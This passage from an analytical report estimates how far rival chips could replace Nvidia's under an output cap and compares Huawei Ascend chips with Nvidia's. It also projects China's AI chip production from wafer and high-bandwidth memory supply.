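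These sales make substitution easier, but most of them would happen without any cap, so they don't count as replacement. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects Google to ship 8 to 9 million TPUs in 2027, 14 to 15 million in 2028 and 16 to 18 million in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to seek about 26 million across 2028 and 2029, more than three-quarters of the total for those years. Customers have already claimed much of the planned growth, so a company that lost its Nvidia supply would need TPUs beyond these numbers.

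AMD sells to anyone, so its chips would be easier to obtain for a customer who couldn't get Nvidia's. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports estimates that AMD will need packaging for 530,000 wafers in 2027, up from 130,000 in 2026. About half of the 2027 figure is for server processors. Even so, if AMD gets that much capacity, its use of packaging for AI chips will have grown about threefold in a year without a cap on Nvidia.

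### What it costs to leave CUDA

Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software layer that Nvidia has developed since 2007. Most AI developers describe their models in PyTorch, a free programming library, instead of writing CUDA code. PyTorch then calls small, carefully tuned programs called kernels, which carry out each operation on the chip. Moving to another chip means replacing the kernels, adapting the code that splits work across thousands of chips, and checking that the model still gives the same results at an acceptable speed.

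Google has tried to remove the first of these obstacles. In October 2026 it released TorchTPU, free software that Google says lets developers run existing PyTorch code on TPUs without rewriting it (Asianet Newsable, *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*). The code may still run slowly. AMD's software closely imitates CUDA, and a tool translates much CUDA code automatically. But specialists still need to retune kernels that a company wrote by hand for Nvidia's chips.

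For an experienced laboratory, the cost of moving its software to a different chip is mostly engineers' time. In a hypothetical case, paying 100 specialists $1 million each to spend a year on the move would cost $100 million. That is 1% of a $10 billion chip order, and the price difference between a TPU and a B300 could repay it many times over. OpenAI's decision to buy TPUs suggests that large laboratories find the cost acceptable. The delay and the risk of errors matter more. In 2025 Anthropic, which had years of experience with TPUs, traced some faulty answers from Claude to problems on its TPU servers, including a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chip.

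An ordinary firm's cost of switching from Nvidia depends on how it uses AI. A firm that pays for access to Claude or Gemini pays nothing to switch, because Anthropic or Google has already made the model run on other chips. One that adapts a free model with standard PyTorch code might need a few weeks of testing. Switching is hardest for a firm with its own CUDA kernels and a small budget. If it spends $1 million a year on chips and needs two engineers for a year at $300,000 each, switching costs 60% of its annual chip budget. Such firms might wait for scarce Nvidia chips or give up the project. But they would reduce the total replacement of Nvidia chips only slightly, because a few very large companies buy most AI compute.

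### A cap on Nvidia alone

These facts allow a rough estimate for a moderate cap, such as freezing Nvidia's output at its 2026 level from the start of 2027. The ranges are judgements because no government has tried such a cap.

- In the first two quarters, rivals replace almost nothing.
- By the fourth quarter, they might use 40–60% of the freed capacity and get 50–70% as much compute from it as Nvidia would have. That replaces about 20–40% of the compute Nvidia is withholding at that point.
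- By the end of the second year, they might use 80–90% of it, with newer chips that get 75–95% as much compute. The replacement rate is then about 60–85%.

If the withheld amount grows steadily over the two years, rivals replace roughly 40–55% of it in total. The cap would delay AI somewhat at first and much less from 2029 on.

Restricting Nvidia's chips would also change who has the compute. Google already held more than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly because of its TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Google would decide who received the extra TPUs. Anthropic, with its large TPU and Trainium contracts, would be better protected than companies that rely on Nvidia. For anyone who wants to slow AI everywhere, the restriction would delay part of the world's chip supply by perhaps a year or so, but it would strengthen Google.

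Nvidia's chips would be harder to replace under a complete ban. Digital Citizen estimates that Nvidia might use about 1.2 million of the 2.7 million CoWoS wafers the industry needs in 2027. Rivals would have to grow by 80% on top of their planned expansion to use Nvidia's share.

### A cap on every AI chip TSMC makes

If the cap covers all designers, they can only compete for shares of a fixed total. TSMC would probably give the freed wafers to phone makers, whose 3-nanometre orders it already cannot fill.

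Other foundries, chiefly Samsung and Intel, are the main alternative source of wafers. Epoch AI's wafer estimates imply that they can make roughly 350,000 to 400,000 wafers a year at 5 nanometres and below, while the processors of all AI chips need about 1.1 million in 2026. If a cap halved that number and AI companies won a quarter of the other foundries' capacity, they would recover about one-sixth of the withheld wafers. But they would first have to redesign their chips, and Samsung already has customers such as Tesla for its advanced lines, so they would more likely replace a few per cent over the first two years, not counting whatever Chinese factories could add.

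The cap's effect would depend heavily on what it limited. If it applied only to TSMC's packaging, designers could have TSMC make the wafers and send them elsewhere to be packaged. DIGITIMES expects companies other than TSMC to package 14% of high-end AI chips in 2027, 聯合新聞網 reports, with Intel due to package some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of that year and Google's TPU v9 in early 2028. If the cap limited the number of chips, designers could make each one larger. Google's new TPU 8i Max, for example, combines two TPU 8i chips in one package, which a limit on packages would count once. A cap on processor wafers for AI chips, or on the total computing power of the finished chips, would avoid both problems.

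## How well a Huawei chip replaces an Nvidia chip

If a government capped TSMC's whole AI output or barred Nvidia from selling to China, Chinese designers, mainly Huawei, would have to supply many of the replacement chips. It takes fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips to replace one Nvidia chip for running a model than for training one.

### Chip against chip

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. In 2026 Huawei added the 950PR and the 950DT, which share a processor but carry different memory. The table compares the ratings of all three with those of four Nvidia chips, including the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The arithmetic column uses 8-bit operations, except that it compares the 910C at 16 bits because that chip lacks the usual 8-bit format. The two prices are again Epoch AI's assumptions, and the other chips have no price on the same basis.

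| Chip | Arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Peak 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | – | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 2 | 144 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | – | 80 | 3.35 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | – | 141 | 4.8 | – |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.3 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | $40,000 |
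| Nvidia Rubin | 8.8 | 35 | 288 | 22 | – |

The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic and about 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. The gap is wider in 4-bit because the B300 triples its speed when it switches from 8-bit to 4-bit, while the 950DT doubles its speed. Developers often run finished models with 4-bit numbers but mostly train them with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, so the 8-bit comparison is fairer for training.

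At the assumed prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, which is smaller than its lead per chip, and the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. If a 950DT cost $30,000 instead, it would provide a third less bandwidth per dollar than a B300.

Memory bandwidth matters most in decode, when a model writes its answer. To write the next token for a group of users, a chip fetches each of the model's weights once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user. If each weight takes up half a byte, that makes four operations per user for each byte fetched. In the time each chip takes to fetch a byte, a 950DT can perform 500 operations and a B300 about 1,700. With up to about 125 users, memory bandwidth therefore limits both chips, and two 950DTs can do the work of one B300. With more than about 420 users, arithmetic speed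 limits both chips, and it takes almost seven 950DTs to match one B300.

The example leaves out each user's stored conversation, which the chip also has to fetch, so bandwidth matters more in practice. In training and in prefill, when the model reads the prompt, a chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so its speed is limited by how fast it does arithmetic. Huawei's chips therefore compare best with Nvidia's in decode.

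Real performance can fall short of the ratings. The 910C's rated arithmetic speed is about 80% of the H100's, but researchers at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, found that it performs about 60% as well, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Atlas 350, a card that contains a 950PR, reaches 1.56 petaflops at 4 bits instead of the 2 petaflops Huawei had announced for the chip, and has slightly less memory and bandwidth than announced, Tom's Hardware reports. Huawei says the card is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 in 4-bit arithmetic, but nobody can check this because the H20 has no 4-bit mode. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, concedes that Ascend chips are slower than imported ones but argues that Chinese buyers can at least count on getting Ascend chips, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

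### Why the Ascend chips are slower

One cause is SMIC's process, which is only about half as dense as TSMC's. Huawei has also made its dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, which Huawei obtained through another company despite US export rules. As a result, the 950 has weaker specifications than its predecessor, which McGuire takes as a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful AI chips in volume.

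Smaller dies waste less silicon because they are less likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect rate. The same calculation gives about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's, so Huawei would get roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer with the 950's smaller die.

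Huawei can also sell imperfect dies as weaker versions of the chip. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026), Shan and Patel found many variants of the 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They attribute the variants to how few dies and memory stacks meet the target, and say that Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. So two chips sold as a 950PR may perform differently.

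Huawei split the 950 into the 950PR and the 950DT because of limits on its memory supply. At the start of 2026, Chinese companies made very little HBM but plenty of the slower memory used in phones. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to phone memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, so Huawei markets it for prefill and saves the faster memory for the 950DT.

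### The plan for 2027 to 2030

Huawei plans to release a new generation of chips every year and says each will double the arithmetic speed of the one before. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) moves the 960DT's release three quarters earlier, to the first quarter of 2027. It lists a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips at 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops) in 8-bit arithmetic, or just under 2 petaflops per chip. If the 960DT is released on schedule, Huawei will match the H100's arithmetic speed more than four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100.

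Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, the 960DT should reach 9.6 terabytes per second, more than a B300 has but less than half of Rubin's 22. The Ascend 970 should follow in 2028 with 288 GB of memory and 14.4 terabytes per second. These figures assume that Huawei's suppliers can make such memory by then.

The 970 would also be the first Ascend to approach the peak arithmetic of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both raise the risk that a costly package fails. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and the gap in arithmetic to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. McGuire forecasts a gap of 17 times in late 2027. The gap can widen while the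 delay stays about the same because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Rubin performs 2.6 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the B300.

Huawei's longer-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of processor circuits. This fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them, and it shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei is trying it first in phone chips. For the 2026 version, it reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre and 41% less power use. It doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process.

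AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip uses about 10 watts, while an AI chip uses hundreds, and the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Defects in each layer also add up. In Epoch AI's example, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. For dies the size of the 950's, the figure would be about 12%. Huawei could raise the share that work by testing dies first and stacking only good ones, but LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, including the bad dies.

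China has some advantages here, including large packaging companies and a memory maker, YMTC, that already bonds layers this way. It can also still import most of the bonding machines. But Nvidia's Feynman chips will reportedly use stacked dies in 2028, two years earlier, and a much denser TSMC process. LogicFolding therefore can't help Huawei replace Nvidia chips this decade, and after that it may only keep the gap from growing.

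### Linking hundreds or thousands of weaker chips

Large models run on many chips at once, so the network between the chips matters too. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 GPUs in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), Huawei's system can do 16-bit arithmetic almost twice as fast as Nvidia's GB200 rack, which uses an earlier Blackwell chip, and has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

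Huawei needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia to achieve this, and its system uses 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much per operation. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that a fleet of 42 CloudMatrix systems, with about 16,000 chips, would draw around 23 megawatts. Patel and colleagues consider the extra power use a minor problem in China, which is adding power stations quickly and is short of chips.

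The connections can also fail. Nvidia links the GPUs within a rack with copper cables, but those are too short to reach across a CloudMatrix's 16 racks. A CloudMatrix therefore contains 6,912 optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar optical system of 256 H100s, then dropped it because it was too expensive, used too much power and was too unreliable.

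Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD is far larger, with up to 8,192 chips. At full size, it matches about 1,200 B300s, or 17 Nvidia racks, in 4-bit arithmetic. In a CloudMatrix or an Nvidia rack, all chips can send data at full speed at once. Huawei can't achieve that with thousands of chips, so the SuperPoD joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which can become congested. Huawei's advertised network speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, so it doesn't account for delays along the way.

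Nvidia's systems have a bottleneck too, because the speed per GPU falls by a factor of nine once data leaves the rack. A SuperPoD can therefore do well when a task needs hundreds of chips but most messages are small or stay local. An important example is running a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer weights to store and fetch.

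Huawei says that customers have installed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip systems, called Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs. It also says that the SuperPoD planned for the Ascend 960 will need only 5,500 new optical units instead of 48,000 ordinary modules, and will run twice as long between faults. In a Huawei simulation, a 100,000-chip cluster used 2.75 times as much of its computing capacity when built from 4,096-chip SuperPoDs as when built from eight-chip servers. But Huawei should have compared the SuperPoDs with Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which already avoid part of the capacity loss seen with eight-chip servers. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the network measurements that outsiders would need to judge the SuperPoDs.

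Larger systems help Huawei's customers use their chips on bigger models, but don't add computing capacity. Each 8,192-chip SuperPoD also leaves fewer chips for other customers, and chip supply is Huawei's tightest constraint.

### Software and inference

Programmers use Ascend chips through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Huawei released CANN in 2018 and began making it open source in August 2025. Weak software can waste most of a chip's speed. AMD's MI355X, for instance, became more than 100 times faster at running DeepSeek's V4 Pro model within about a month of the model's release, as engineers replaced slow general-purpose code. The Ascend 950 should be easier to program than earlier Ascend chips because Huawei added hardware support for the way CUDA programs divide their work.

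CANN's support for DeepSeek's models has improved quickly. CANN and CUDA were the only systems that ran V4 properly on the day DeepSeek released it in April 2026, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026). A year earlier, only CUDA could run DeepSeek's previous models properly on the first day. DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind and served some customers on Huawei chips from the start. SGLang, a free program for serving models, also documents how to run V4 Flash, a smaller version of V4, on Ascend chips, and has similar instructions for Kimi K2.6, from another Chinese developer.

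The most detailed performance figures come from DeepSeek. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips. DeepSeek raised the speed at which a 950DT generates output (decode) from about 2,500 to 6,800 tokens per second by spreading the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32 and improving the software. TecnoAndroid calculates that this is about 30% of the speed of Nvidia's GB200 at the same response time. When processing prompts (prefill), the 950DT handles 26,030 tokens per second, compared with 77,740 for the Nvidia chip.

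By these figures, DeepSeek needs a little over three 950DTs to replace one Blackwell chip in either stage. Based on bandwidth ratings alone, two would be enough for decode, so the 950DT does worse at decode in practice than on paper. If it costs half as much as a Blackwell chip, DeepSeek gets about 40% less decode output per dollar from it, which is a moderate penalty for a company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips.

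Other companies may get worse results than DeepSeek, whose engineers know the model and have worked closely with Huawei. The released code needs a recent version of CANN and leaves out parts of a full online service, such as the system that divides requests between machines, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*.

There is less independent evidence. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues said they were planning to test Huawei's chips against the H200 and B200 under equal conditions. In October, Shan and Patel published their own measurements of a 950PR, but these covered single components, such as how long the chip waits for its memory, and don't show how fast it runs a whole model. They still call Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA and points out that Chinese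 developers still choose Nvidia when they can. These views could both be right, because a skilled team can make a few important models run well on Ascend long before ordinary programmers can run whatever they want on it without trouble.

### Training

Training is more demanding, partly because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a training run, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

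Since then, a team led by Huawei has reportedly used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, adjusting all of its weights. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) attributes the claim to the Shenzhen city government. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. That first stage, pre-training, usually takes far more computing. The result therefore shows that Ascend chips can update a very large model, but not that they can train one from scratch. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference but were struggling with training.

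DeepSeek's next model, V5, could show how well Huawei's chips replace Nvidia's. The company plans to train it on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) describes a report in The Information that DeepSeek wants to start training on the 950DT at the end of 2026 and that Huawei engineers are working in its offices. DeepSeek has already released Ascend versions of its tools for calculation and for communication between chips. But it measured the communication tool on an experimental setup that engineers had adjusted by hand, so those results may not carry over to a full training run.

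Even if V5 succeeds, training on Huawei's chips will still take many more chips than training on Nvidia's. Matching 10,000 B300s in 8-bit arithmetic takes about 44,000 950DTs, even if the software uses both equally well. That is roughly one in seven of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. One or two Chinese developers could assemble such a cluster, but this would leave fewer of Huawei's best inference chips for everyone else.

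## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei needs several Ascend chips to replace one Nvidia chip, so the number it can make matters a great deal. Each chip needs processor dies, memory and packaging, and the scarcest of these limits how many chips Huawei can finish. In 2026 that is high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### Lithography machines and wafers

ASML is not allowed to sell its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China, so SMIC makes its best chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type whose light has a longer wavelength. SMIC prints the same layer in several passes to get finer features than one exposure allows, which slows production and causes more defects. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process before the end of the decade.

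China has plenty of DUV machines for now. ASML's NXT:1980 can make 7-nanometre-class chips, and export rules still allowed ASML to sell it to China, even to some SMIC factories, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Chinese companies also ordered years' worth of equipment before new restrictions took effect. Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

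China could not yet replace these imports. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing advanced DUV machines. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues estimate that it could make 45,000 wafers a month of chips at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and they call these numbers conservative. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese goal of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within two years, and 500,000 by 2030. Reaching 100,000 would be a fivefold increase, which implies a starting point of only about 20,000.

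By a rough calculation, Huawei would need about 4,500 of these wafers a month to make the roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026. About 140 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer. If 35% of them work, as in Epoch AI's example of defect rates, a wafer provides about 49 good dies, enough for about 25 chips with two dies each. The calculation also assumes that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging. Huawei will also make about 430,000 of the older 910C, whose dies are larger and more often defective. If SMIC made all of those dies too, the total would be about 11,000 wafers a month. That is less than a fifth of SMIC's capacity on the higher estimate but more than half on the lower one. SMIC also makes Huawei's phone processors on the same lines.

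Huawei is building its own factories, which could ease the demand on SMIC's factories. Other Chinese phone companies, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, still have TSMC make their processors, so SMIC doesn't need to reserve wafers for them. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies.

But SMIC can't fill a new order quickly. JP Morgan estimates that turning a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, Tom's Hardware reports.

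### The dies that Huawei got from TSMC

Until recently, Huawei got chips from TSMC as well as SMIC. It evaded US export rules by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through a Chinese company called Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two, so Huawei could make at most about 2.9 million 910Bs or 1.45 million 910Cs from them.

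By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, some from TSMC and some from SMIC, so shipments in those years overstate how many dies SMIC was making at the time. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, and Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will use them up that year.

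### Memory from abroad and from Chinese factories

Huawei also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by the end of the month. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between the announcement and the deadline. By the deadline China had bought about 13 million stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. A 910C uses eight of these 16 GB stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

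Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the memory stacks went to Huawei. After subtracting the memory used in chips Huawei had already made, and allowing for packaging failures, it calculates that enough remained at the start of 2026 for 280,000 more 910Cs.

After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. CXMT mostly makes ordinary memory for phones, computers and servers. At the end of 2025, it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They estimate that 35% of its dies for HBM3, the generation Nvidia used in the H100, pass the first tests and that 70% of the stacks then survive assembly, which leaves only about a quarter of the potential output.

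CXMT did little better with the next generation, HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that they performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. No Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

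CXMT also has a financial reason to favor ordinary memory, which has much higher profit margins than its HBM. CXMT's stock-market prospectus lists no HBM project. Wang and colleagues still expect its HBM production to grow quickly, because they think the Chinese government will press the company to make HBM for AI chips.

The other possible Chinese supplier of HBM is XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it. But Tom's Hardware reports that XMC's HBM line has been under construction since early 2024, with no confirmed production. If XMC makes none, Huawei gets about 12% less Chinese HBM in 2026 than Epoch AI assumes.

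A bigger uncertainty is the type of memory in the 950PR, the chip that makes up half of Huawei's expected output in 2026. Epoch AI thinks it is close to phone memory, while Tom's Hardware calls it HBM. Huawei hasn't named the manufacturer. If the memory is HBM, Huawei has a much larger source of HBM than Epoch AI assumes, but the chip's low bandwidth makes this less likely.

### Packaging

China has several large packaging companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, and export rules restrict packaging equipment less than lithography equipment. Tongfu already works closely with CXMT. Epoch AI assumes that packaging won't limit Huawei's output before 2029. If packaging does limit output before then, Epoch AI's estimates of what Huawei can make from Chinese HBM are too high.

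Packaging could become a bigger problem when Huawei moves to the Ascend 960 and 970, which need more silicon in each package. TSMC plans to increase the size of its packages from 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Huawei's suppliers haven't shown that they can mass-produce anything similar.

### What Huawei can make from this memory

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by counting the memory from each source and working out how many chips that memory could supply. The last column gives these chip counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), based on the chips' rated speeds.

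| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

That total is just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100e for the year, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. More than 40% of Huawei's total depends on foreign HBM, most of which comes from a stockpile Huawei can use only once.

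The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Two distributors of Samsung's memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly helped to get HBM into China, and Epoch AI treats any revenue they earned above their normal level as coming from smuggling. It assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte and an 80% share for Huawei, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025.

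Epoch AI also calculates how many AI chips Huawei could make through 2028 using only HBM from CXMT and XMC. It takes CXMT's wafer numbers from SemiAnalysis, Wang and Patel's research firm.

| Input | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers for HBM, per month | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| Nvidia's share of the world's HBM | 52% | 44% | 44% |

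CXMT reaches these wafer numbers only at the end of each year, and a wafer takes another five months to become part of a finished chip. If CXMT's production rises steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, the wafers that end up in that year's chips average about 9,000 a month. Epoch AI's adjustments for these two delays cut its estimate for 2026 by a factor of four.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output grows to about 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia's approaches 100 million. Huawei's output therefore stays at or below about 1% of Nvidia's. The total memory bandwidth of Huawei's chips, which matters more when a model is generating text, rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Both calculations leave out chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR. Including the 950PR brings Huawei's output from Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or roughly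 2% of Nvidia's.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power comes mainly from its larger memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 its faster processors contribute almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a total gap of almost 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but gets nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap is still about 100 times. Memory still limits how many chips Huawei can make in 2028. Huawei could get more computing power by putting more processor dies beside the same amount of memory, but would then need more of SMIC's wafers.

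Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher and deliberately optimistic. It assumes that by the end of that year Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate also depends on guesses about the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei hasn't published. Some other estimates put China's memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by then, which would lower Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million H100e.

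### Why other estimates differ

Published estimates for the same year can differ by a factor of four or more. Patel and colleagues' estimates date from September 2025. McGuire's, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, include a median case and a high case in which Huawei makes twice as many chips. The Wire China, a news magazine, has described a paper in which Nvidia gave the US government its own estimates and argued that it should be allowed to sell to China. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises a Bloomberg report on Huawei's own plan.

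| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Compute in 2026, relative to Nvidia | What the numbers cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – | – | AI chips made in China |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | – | All Ascends in 2025; only 910Cs with CXMT's HBM in 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | under 4% | All Ascends |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | about 2% | Ascend 910C and 950 |
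| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | about 4% | Ascend 910C and 950 |
| Nvidia's paper | 1 million | over 700,000 | – | Huawei's sales in 2025; 910Cs that SMIC will have made by the end of 2026 |
| Huawei's plan | about 300,000 | 600,000 | – | Only the 910C |

Some of the differences come from counting dies as chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for only 800,000 chips with two dies each. Nvidia's paper cites a Reuters report that Huawei had stockpiled 2 to 3 million AI chips made by TSMC. That is close to Patel and colleagues' count of 2.9 million dies, so Reuters may have been counting dies too. If so, the stockpile would be enough for at most half as many 910Cs.

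Estimates also differ in whether they include stockpiled parts. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips might leave out those with TSMC dies, which would explain much of the difference from Patel and colleagues' 805,000. For 2026, Patel and colleagues counted only the chips that could be made with CXMT's HBM, and their total is close to the 240,000 that Epoch AI expects to be made with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's full estimate is 1.5 million, and most of the difference consists of 950PRs and of 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory. Patel and colleagues published ten days before Huawei announced the 950PR, and they considered phone memory unsuitable for leading language models.

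Chip counts are also a poor measure of compute. Nvidia warned in its paper that Huawei could "satisfy global AI chip demand", but didn't mention how much slower Huawei's chips are. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher quoted by The Wire China, points out that the United States will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs between January 2025 and the end of 2026. Even a stockpile of 3 million would be only 5% of that.

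Nvidia wanted permission to sell to China, and McGuire helped to design the US chip controls as a government official, so both had reasons to favour certain numbers. But even McGuire's high case, which doubles the top public estimates of Huawei's output, puts Huawei at only about 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. The difference between 1 and 2 million Huawei chips in 2026 matters a lot to Chinese developers but changes the world's total compute very little.

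### Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu

Other Chinese designers need the same wafers and memory as Huawei. Cambricon plans to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Up to 300,000 of them would be its Siyuan 590 and 690 processors. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also increasing production of their own chips.

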